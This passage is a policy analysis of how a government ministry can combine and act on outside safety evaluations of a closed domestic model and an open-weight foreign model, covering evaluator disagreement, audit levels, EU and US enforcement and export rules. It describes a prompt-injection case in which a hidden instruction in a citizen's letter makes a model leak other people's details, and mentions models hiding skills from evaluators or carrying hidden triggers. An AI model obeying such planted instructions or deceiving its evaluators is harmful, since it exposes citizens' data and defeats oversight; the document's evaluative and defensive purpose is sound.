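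The lag also depends on how fast the leading models improve, so it can change even when the trailing model doesn't. UK AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on hacking for GLM-5.3 in October. It uses a different set of tests, combining about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model can build an attack on a known flaw, so its figure isn't clear evidence that the gap is widening.

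In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the lag could reach nine months as Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips and to American models' outputs. The same article notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse. The new tests could therefore explain part of the apparent change in the company's rankings.

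Price comparisons also vary with the benchmark and the comparison model. Depending on the benchmark, CAISI found V4 Pro from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar overall capability. UK AISI put V4 Pro's cost at $0.28 per hacking task, about 98% less than the $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A buyer should compare V4 Pro with the model they would otherwise use.

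### Testing the same model together

Evaluators can avoid some of these disputes by planning their tests together. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They covered the same broad subjects, including biology and hacking, but each institute ran its own tests. Readers got two assessments of each model, but the institutes did not check whether they would get the same score on the same tasks.

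The two institutes tested Kimi K3 jointly in July 2026 and produced a single set of findings. According to NIST, the model's overall hacking score still had a wider margin of error than other models' scores, because it came from only one benchmark of 41 tasks.

The international network of government AI institutes has tried to improve testing methods. In its first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 model. The tests covered general knowledge, multilingual ability and whether the model invented facts that were not in a text it was given.

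Singapore's institute led the next exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The models' safeguards varied in strength with the language and the kind of harm. The AI systems grading the answers also disagreed with human graders, and were more reliable in some languages than in others. A lower score in Telugu could therefore reflect a weaker safeguard, a poor translation or unreliable grading. The ministry should have people fluent in the country's official language check a sample of the prompts and the grades.

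A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. It involved Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants aimed to improve the testing methods rather than rank the models. This was sensible because an agent may fail when a tool breaks or the instructions are unclear, and a percentage score does not distinguish these failures from a lack of ability.

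Developers have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards and published their findings in August. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy without web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

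The ranking depends on how the evaluator treats a refusal. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model gets 20 right, gets 10 wrong and refuses 70, while another gets 50 right, gets 40 wrong and refuses 10. An evaluator that counts errors will rank the first model higher, and one that counts correct answers will rank the second higher. Each company was also testing a competitor and knew its own models much better, so outsiders should treat the exchange as a useful check rather than an independent ranking.

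### What each country counts as a risk

Evaluators in different countries may also test for different dangers. The threshold in the American executive order of June 2026 concerns only hacking, although CAISI's public tests also cover biology and, in some reports, political narratives. The AI Security Institute's early priorities included chemical and biological misuse, hacking, autonomous action and effects on society, such as manipulation.

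The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. A model could therefore fall below the American threshold and still need extensive testing in Europe.

China's standards focus more on what a model tells its users. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). It will include 31 risks in five categories, with automated and human tests for invented facts, data leaks and jailbreaks.

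China's national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the benchmark probably builds on it. The standard's list includes discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights and content that threatens state power. It mostly concerns unacceptable answers rather than how much a model could help an expert attacker. Evaluators could therefore learn about a model's refusals from a good result on the benchmark, but not about its hacking ability.

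The September 2026 version of China's safety governance framework is closer to Western concerns about advanced models because it warns about models that deceive evaluators. Earlier editions also covered the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. These warnings are not binding, so a Chinese developer can follow the mandatory rules without producing the evidence that a European evaluator wants.

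The standards conflict on political content. A model that repeats the Chinese government's account of Xinjiang does worse on CAISI's test of party narratives, but one that contradicts it could fail a Chinese content test. The institutes have no technical way to reconcile these results. They could still share results on hacking, biological misuse and resistance to jailbreaks, where they try to measure much the same thing.

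### A minimum record for reusing a result

An evaluator that wants to reuse another evaluator's result needs enough detail to repeat part of the test and recognise differences in method. The table lists a practical minimum of details to share.

| Record | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and test date; for open weights, file hashes and any compression; the hosting company |
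| Safeguards | Which filters and refusals were active, and any further training by the evaluator |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, task identifiers, language and translation method, and whether the tasks were public |
| Harness | Software version, tools, memory, standing instructions and internet access |
| Elicitation | Techniques and staff time for each model, and whether the evaluator tuned prompts on separate tasks |
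| Budget | Tokens, time, number of attempts and reasoning setting |
| Scoring | The rule for success, who or what graded the answers, and the treatment of cheating, refusals and crashes |
| Results | The outcome of every attempt, with the margin of error and the method for combining scores |
| Comparison models | The same details for every other model in the comparison |
| Independence | Who paid, what access the developer withheld and who could change the report |

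CAISI already publishes much of this for V4 Pro. Its report lists the hardware, agent software and token budgets, and states that CAISI used the developer's recommended settings. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on one benchmark to check its set-up. But CAISI reports a percentage for each benchmark rather than the outcome of each attempt, so another evaluator cannot make the task-by-task comparison in the example above.

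Publishing everything would let developers train on private tasks, and the logs of a hacking test might contain working attacks. An evaluator can instead publish the percentages and settings and share the tasks and logs confidentially with other institutes. It can also publish a hash of the task file, so a later reviewer can confirm that nobody changed the tasks after seeing the results.

For Model B, the ministry should ask both evaluators for these records before paying for a new test. If either cannot provide the logs, the ministry's own evaluator can rerun a sample of that evaluator's tasks with the same settings. This costs much less than repeating the whole evaluation and will usually reveal a large error in the set-up.

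## Turning several evaluations into one decision

Once the ministry knows why its evaluators got different scores for Model B, it still has to decide whether to use the model. Besides the scores, it may have a jailbreak test, a review of a company's safety practices and an unverified statement from a developer. Averaging these would be meaningless because they are evidence about different things.

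The ministry can start by listing the claims that must be true before it approves a model. If Model B is to draft letters to citizens, it must ignore malicious instructions hidden in incoming mail, state the law correctly in the country's language and have no hidden behaviour that could harm the ministry. The ministry then matches each finding to the claim it supports or undermines. A good mathematics score cannot make up for a failed test of whether malicious instructions can hijack the model. However many reports the ministry has, the claim about hidden behaviour is unproven if none of them covers it.

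Good results on separate parts may not hold for the whole system either. Brundage and colleagues note that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when software links many of its actions together. Strong controls outside the model can also keep a risky model fairly safe. Somebody therefore has to test the system the ministry will use, with its mailbox and databases attached.

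### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose grade the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the reader still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; written statements; a few interviews | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–$600,000 |
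| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
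| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independently chosen teams; hardware checks; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | That nobody has a way to cheat that the system's designers never thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might test a system for three weeks and report no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor could easily miss a skill that appears only with sophisticated elicitation, or a second system that the company did not mention.

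At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a determined fraud. At AAL-3 the auditor also tracks the company's computing power to see whether any large training run is missing from the records, and someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China might one day require it.

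Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. METR's agreement with Anthropic seems to provide much of the access AAL-2 requires. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. These dates are loose estimates, as are the cost figures.

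Model A's two-week evaluation would be at the bottom of AAL-1 at best, and would say very little about the rest of the company.

Model B does not fit the scale, which Brundage and colleagues wrote mainly for closed models. Model B's evaluator has the weights, which the scale reserves for AAL-3, but lacks the written statements and interviews that even AAL-1 requires. Evaluators of Chinese models are usually in this position. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. The 12 on American models all came from partnerships with developers, while the three on Chinese models had no company involvement.

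A single label would mislead here, as it would with the access levels AL1 to AL3, so the ministry should write "full access to the weights, no evidence from the developer". Some of the missing evidence matters less to a buyer that runs its own copy, since the developer cannot quietly change that copy. The missing training records still matter when checking for hidden behaviour.

### Compliance reviews and the developer's own tests

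A compliance review is narrower than an audit. It checks whether a company follows its own safety framework (its published rules for managing severe risks). *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough.

Many commitments in these frameworks are too general to check directly, so the company or a contractor can first break each one into concrete controls that a reviewer can check with a yes or no. For example, if a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after release, the reviewer might check whether it has named two people to monitor the case and whether it holds a threat review every quarter.

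A company could pass every check and still be unsafe if its framework is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers, and the median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. The audit in Illinois's SB 315 has a similar limit. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), it covers compliance with the requirements in the same section of the bill, one of which is to publish a framework.

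Homewood and colleagues describe three ways for a company to respond to a failed review. It can carry on, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Even their most comprehensive package uses the second option, and it lets the company define the key areas beforehand and pick out the findings it agrees with. This may be the most a voluntary scheme can get, but a buyer should not assume a failed review will stop a release.

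The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessment can complement a developer's internal safety work but cannot replace it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Both are right that a company's staff know its systems better than outside evaluators do. But treating outside results as a supplement suits a developer deciding on a release, whose own tests come first. A buyer has more reason to start with the independent results and use the developer's tests to fill gaps.

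### What a second clean result is worth

Suppose both of the ministry's evaluators report no serious danger. The second report should make the ministry more confident, but how much more depends on whether the evaluators would make the same mistakes. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before any testing, the chance that the model is dangerous is 10%. Each evaluator catches 70% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones. Write p for the starting chance, s for the share of dangerous models caught and c for the share of safe models cleared. After one clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

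p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c] = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.855) ≈ 3.4%

In a group of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The evaluator clears 30 of those along with 855 safe ones, so 30 of the 885 cleared models are dangerous.

If the second evaluator's errors are unrelated to the first's, the formula uses the squares of (1 − s) and c:

0.1 × 0.3² / (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.95²) ≈ 1.1%

If the errors have a correlation of r, (1 − s)² becomes (1 − s)² + rs(1 − s), and c² becomes c² + rc(1 − c). A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the evaluators always give the same result. With r = 0.5:

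0.1 × 0.195 / (0.1 × 0.195 + 0.9 × 0.92625) ≈ 2.3%

| Result | How often a dangerous model gets it | How often a safe model gets it | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean result | 30% | 95% | 3.4% |
| Two clean, independent errors | 9% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Two clean, correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% | 93% | 2.3% |

If the two evaluators' errors are independent, the second evaluator misses 30% of the dangerous models that the first missed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it misses 65% of them. If the correlation is 1, the second report adds no information and the chance stays at 3.4%.

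Evaluators who share methods tend to miss the same problems. If both use the same public questions and well-known jailbreaks, a model that hides a skill from one will probably hide it from the other. Shared limits on access have the same effect. Two evaluators who each get four days with a filtered version of the model will both miss a problem that takes three weeks to find, even if they never speak to each other. They may also rely on the same false statement from the developer.

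The Frontier Model Forum puts more weight on agreement between evaluators who used different methods, and AAL-4 requires teams with "no shared dependencies". For Model B, the ministry would learn more from one evaluator who attacks the model through its inputs and another who studies its internals than from two who run the same tests. Neither evaluator would have the training records, so they would still tend to make some of the same errors about hidden behaviour.

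If using a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad for the ministry as turning down a safe one, it should buy only when the chance of danger is below about 2% (1 in 51). Two clean reports are enough if the errors are independent, which puts the chance of danger at 1.1%, but not if the correlation is 0.5, which puts it at 2.3%.

Real evaluators do not know their catch rates this precisely. If each caught only 40% of dangerous models, the chance that a model is dangerous after one clean result would be 6.6%. A trial with planted flaws could give a rough estimate of the catch rate, although real flaws might be harder to find. The formulas also assume that both evaluators are looking for the same danger. OpenAI's four embedded assessors mostly examine different questions, so four clean reports from them would cover more risks but do little to confirm one another.

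### When the evaluators disagree

Suppose one evaluator clears the model and the other raises an alarm. With the same invented numbers, the chance of danger is about 33%, well above the original 10%. The correlation doesn't change this figure, because it reduces the chance of a split result by the same proportion for safe and dangerous models.

One rule is to follow the strictest finding. With two independent evaluators, this stops 91 of the 100 dangerous models, compared with 70 for a single evaluator. It also stops 88 of the 900 safe models, up from 45, and with five evaluators it would stop about 200. The rule makes most sense for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. But it lets the least careful evaluator block a model alone, and it gives developers subject to it a reason to hire fewer evaluators.

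A panel of experts can instead consider why the findings differ. This helps when the evaluators agree on what happened but disagree on what it means, such as whether a model that completes half of a simulated attack would help a real criminal. The panel should not simply count votes. If a third independent evaluator also clears the model, the vote is two to one in its favour, but the chance of danger is still about 13%, higher than before anyone tested it. In this example, an alarm is much stronger evidence than a clean result because evaluators rarely raise an alarm about a safe model but often miss a dangerous one.

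Repeating the tests is better when the dispute is about a fact, such as whether the model sent out a password. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who replicate a developer's tests often focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repetition takes time, and repeating a flawed method may reproduce the flaw. A developer could also keep asking for new tests until the model passes one, so the parties should set the number of repeats beforehand and count every result.

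The last option is to let the decision-maker choose and give written reasons. This makes one identifiable person responsible, and that person can consider matters no evaluator tested, such as the drawbacks of having no model at all. But they may pick whichever report is convenient. Written reasons discourage this only if someone with the power to object reads them.

The ministry could sensibly treat the strictest finding as binding while the dispute lasts, repeat any test whose results are in doubt, and take questions of interpretation to a small panel. The responsible official would then decide and give reasons, whether or not the panel agreed.

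Reviewers can also accept a conclusion and reject the evidence for it. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion but judges the evidence inadequate. The lowest available answer to the survey's most important question was "<50% chance", so an employee who chose it could have meant 1% or 49%. Anthropic followed up with five employees who had first given other answers. One of the five never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

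METR accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports of such automation during the model's months in public use. It graded each objection as minor, significant or critical, and found none critical. If it had recorded only "agrees", readers would not have learned that Anthropic's survey could not support the same claim about a more capable model.

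METR also wrote an updated review, which left out the objection about the miscounted answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR (2026) published both versions and recommends the original. That was a good choice, since the updated version alone would make Anthropic's first attempt look better than it was. Anthropic had the right to veto publication during this pilot and did not use it, but a dissent is not a dependable safeguard if the company it criticises can suppress it.

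### Who makes the decision

The final decision currently belongs to different people in different settings, and the decisions themselves are not equivalent.

| Decision-maker | What it decides | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to release, delay or withdraw a model | Its board; regulators and courts where a law applies |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | Senior officials and Congress, with the benchmark classified |
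| European Commission | Whether a developer has broken the AI Act, and what it must do | The EU's courts |
| Public buyer | Whether to use a model, in which version and on what conditions | Usually a minister, parliament and public auditors |

A developer can weigh the outside reports however it likes unless it has promised otherwise. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director controls the standard and how it is applied. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for federal use. Because these centres depend on the government for money, not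 on developers, they would probably be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

In the EU, a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, and the Commission can use its powers under the AI Act afterwards. A public buyer can refuse to buy a model. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public purchasing, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A strict audit requirement would amount to a ban on Model B, because its developer would never agree to an audit. The ministry would need to say in advance whether it will accept other evidence.

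These arrangements leave nobody accountable for several questions. The NSA's label does not govern a model's release. Nobody in the ministry's country decided that Model B was safe to publish, and its developer is not accountable to anyone there. Homewood and colleagues warn that when several firms carry out a review together, responsibility for the outcome can become unclear. Each evaluator is accountable for its own report, but nobody is accountable for what the reports mean together unless the buyer or regulator gives that job to a named person.

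Developers also rarely have to reply to what evaluators find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identifies 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Companies probably ignored a smaller share than that, because a response counted only if the company explicitly credited the finding, which excluded quiet fixes. Of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on government policy, and only one case involved binding action.

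Requiring a written response to each significant finding by a fixed date would close much of this gap without dictating what the response must be. The Belfer Center study concludes that formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up, like those in other industries, could make companies act more consistently. For Model B, the ministry itself would have to write the response and say what it will do about each finding on its own machines.

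### What the record should contain

The record should show later officials why the ministry made its decision and what would change it. For Model B, the record might look like this, again with invented details.

| Entry | Example for Model B |
|---|---|
| Decision and person responsible | The head of digital services approves the model for drafting letters on an isolated network; an employee must approve every letter |
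| Evidence used | Two capability reports, with the reason for the 14-point gap; one hijacking test of the ministry's own system; no evidence from the developer |
| Overlap between evaluators | Same task set and same missing training records, so the reports count as less than two independent results |
| Questions not tested | Hidden triggers; behaviour over more than one day of continuous use |
| Dissent | The second evaluator would exclude letters about benefit refusals. The official disagrees because an employee approves each letter |
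| Findings and replies | Each significant finding, with the ministry's action and its deadline |
| Date for review | In six months, or sooner if the ministry changes the weights, adds a tool or learns of a serious flaw |

The list of untested questions is the entry people are most likely to leave out, because it makes the decision look weaker. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo has committed to naming the questions it could not assess in both reports of its OpenAI assessment.

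For a closed model like Model A, the record also needs an entry on what the developer withheld. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and judged the redactions by their scope, their stated justification, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and their materiality. Materiality matters most to a buyer, who should have less confidence in a conclusion that the redacted information could have changed. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The ministry could apply the same rule and record the claim as unsupported.

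Someone should be responsible for reviewing Model B's approval by the review date. If nobody has renewed the approval by then, it should lapse, so that the ministry has to look at the evidence again to keep using the model.

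## Acting on the result when the developer is abroad

Suppose the ministry has used both models for three months when its evaluator finds the same flaw in each. An instruction hidden in a citizen's letter can make the model copy details from other people's files into the draft reply. Employees have caught every case so far. The ministry and its government have six possible responses, and most of them work much better on Model A.

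| Measure | Model A (closed, domestic developer) | Model B (open-weight, foreign developer) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a fix | The developer can repair the service for every customer | The developer does not reply, so the ministry repairs its own copy |
| Set conditions of use | Works inside the ministry | Works inside the ministry |
| Exclude from public purchasing | The developer loses sales | The developer loses little, because it was giving the model away |
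| Require hosts or sellers to act | Seldom necessary, because the developer controls the service | Stops new downloads and hosted services, but leaves private copies |
| Restrict the market | The developer can switch off access in the country | Law-abiding companies stop using it; other people may not |
| Fine | The government can collect from a domestic company | The government can collect only if the developer has assets or business within reach |

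The ministry should start with conditions of use, because they don't depend on either developer. If the drafting software opens only the file of the person who wrote the letter, the model can't leak anyone else's details, even if it still follows the hidden instruction. The ministry should also report the flaw to both developers and warn other public bodies that use Model B, without publishing the exact wording of the attack.

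A government has more influence over a closed model before its release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether American agencies might use the voluntary early-access period to win concessions from developers, but Model B's developer offers no such period.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

The weights are an ordinary computer file. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch it off, and anyone who has the file can copy it again. If Hugging Face deleted Model B, new downloads from its site would stop, but the Chinese platform ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, might keep the model available, and existing copies would still work.

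Criminals are the users least likely to comply when a model is withdrawn. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used another DeepSeek model to breach South Korean banks in September and October 2026. Banning these models from government offices would not have stopped the attackers in either case.

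Governments can still put pressure on cloud hosts, particularly over the largest models. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter. Few users own enough specialised hardware to run a model that size, so most would rent the hardware or use a host's copy of the model. Small models can run on a laptop without a cloud host.

A regulator may also have authority over the company hosting a model when it has none over the developer. Z.ai offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Z.ai is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, but that list restricts exports to Z.ai and doesn't forbid Americans to use its models. A government that wanted Amazon to stop offering the models would need a different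 rule.

Regulators can also put pressure on companies that build products on a foreign model. These companies have customers and contracts, and a regulator can require them to name the base model, repair the product or stop selling it. For example, Anysphere could change Composer 2 for all its customers at once, even though Moonshot could not repair every copy of the Kimi model that Composer 2 is built on.

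Italy's action against DeepSeek shows that a regulator's reach depends on how a model is distributed. In January 2025 the Italian data-protection authority asked the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both authorities were concerned with data that the app's users sent to China, so neither action affected Italian or German companies that ran the weights on their own machines.

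### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the most detailed legal route to a foreign developer, which the Act calls a "provider". Under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for download counts as placing it on the EU market, which brings the provider under the Act.

Providers must normally prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

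Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the regulator somebody to question, but the representative may know only what the provider has told it.

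The developer of an open-source model needs no representative and does not have to prepare the technical documentation, provided the licence is free and open and the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Neither exemption applies to a model with systemic risk.

Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open if it bans commercial use or makes users above a certain size negotiate separately. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new Chinese licences require large users to negotiate, so those models would probably lose the exemption even though anyone can download them.

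A developer might also try to avoid the Act by excluding the EU in its licence. Under the guidelines, if the exclusion is clear and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the provider and takes on the developer's duties. It would then have to document training that it knows almost nothing about, which gives it a strong reason to choose another model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules in four ways:

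1. It can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. It can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code.
3. It can require the provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to supply information or access can also lead to a fine.

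A group with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €3 billion, and a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could face one of up to €15 million. Fines would be easier to collect from a conglomerate like Alibaba, which has European business to lose, than from a laboratory that only uploads free model weights and may have nothing the Commission can seize.

If Model B has systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to withdraw it, but that would remove only the official copy. The Act addresses these orders to the provider, so it is less clear what an independent host would have to do. If Model B is below the systemic-risk threshold and truly open, the Commission could enforce little more than the copyright policy and the training summary, unless it first designated the model as having systemic risk.

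By late November 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had restricted or fined any non-EU provider under these powers. This is weak evidence of how it will use them, because the powers were less than four months old and an investigation can remain confidential for much longer. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including the original versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, also have until August 2027 to comply.

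Most of the non-EU companies that signed the Code of Practice are American. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Canada's Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Chinese developers have not signed, which removes a convenient source of evidence that they comply with the Act, but they must still show their compliance by other means.

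### How the United States uses its purchasing power

The United States has no equivalent power to withdraw a general-purpose model and acts mainly as a buyer. CAISI has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. According to NIST, the memorandum supports evaluation during federal procurement for USAi, the GSA's platform where agencies can try out and use AI models.

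The government has the most bargaining power when it tests a model before buying it, because a developer that wants federal customers has a reason to answer questions and fix flaws. This approach works for Model A, but Model B has no seller, and an employee could download it without a purchase. A purchasing rule therefore has to cover use as well, and contractors have to disclose which models their products contain.

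The government has already excluded one foreign developer. An order from the Department of Homeland Security keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The two House committees that investigated Chinese models want to go much further. Their November report makes 12 recommendations, which include:

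- banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work
- removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- preventing recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them
- extending the existing federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek

Other recommendations cover building American alternatives, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit copying and working with allies. These are proposals from two committee chairmen, and many would require Congress to pass a law.

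The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison works well for tracing, since a renamed model is even harder to find than a radio on a tower, but less well for replacement, since DoorDash expected to replace most of its Chinese models quickly.

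In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their models on billions of tokens taken from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Some of its details need correcting. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of both.

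The advisory's three immediate actions are for American AI companies: detect suspicious use, alter the answers given to suspected copiers, and share information about them. The advisory doesn't help a buyer judge whether a Chinese model is safe to run, because whether a model came from illicit copying or honest research doesn't determine whether it will resist a malicious email.

The advice could, however, cause trouble for evaluators of American models. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use, new accounts that quickly reach their limits and coordinated activity across accounts among the signs of copying. A foreign institute running a large automated test through the public service could look much the same. The agencies suggest that companies may send suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling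 them. An evaluator treated this way would publish scores that are too low and not know why. It should tell the developer about the test beforehand or, if secrecy matters, repeat some questions from an ordinary account and compare the answers.

### The case against excluding models by origin

The most obvious objection to exclusion is cost. According to Uren's summary of the House report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That is the extreme case, and the report does not include an estimate of what companies pay to run open models on their own machines. When CAISI compared the cost of finishing a task, it found much smaller differences, and American models were sometimes cheaper. But even a price three times as high would matter to a small company.

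Users would also lose some of the control that open weights provide. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility", whereas it could fully adapt an open one. In a July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the committees' chairmen acknowledged the lower costs and greater customisation, and called for tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk uses, along with stronger American open models. Uren likewise wants the United States to build up its own open-weight developers, because companies without a good domestic alternative will keep choosing Chinese models.

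Excluding an inspectable foreign model can also leave an overseer with less evidence, because the ministry might replace it with a closed American model that its evaluator cannot inspect.

A rule based on origin also treats very different models alike. A ban on Chinese models would exclude both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models, even though GLM-5.2 did much better on CAISI's hijacking tests. It would also allow an American model with the same weaknesses as DeepSeek's.

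The best argument for excluding foreign models is that tests can't measure some of their risks. No evaluator can rule out a hidden trigger, and a government may reasonably trust some developers less than others, especially if a rival state can give them orders. Relying on a foreign model is also risky even when it works perfectly, because the supplier can change its terms or stop publishing new versions.

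These reasons justify keeping a model out of a power station's control system or a military network. They are much weaker for an office tool that writes letters on an isolated network, where an employee checks every letter. A sensible rule would set the same security tests for every model, whatever its origin. For the most dangerous uses, it would accept only models whose developers let a trusted auditor examine how they were trained. Most Chinese models and many American ones would fail that last condition today.

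### China's draft export rules

The developer's own government can give orders that a foreign regulator can't. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, had told Shen (2026) in July that China might come to see its most capable open models as too dangerous to release.

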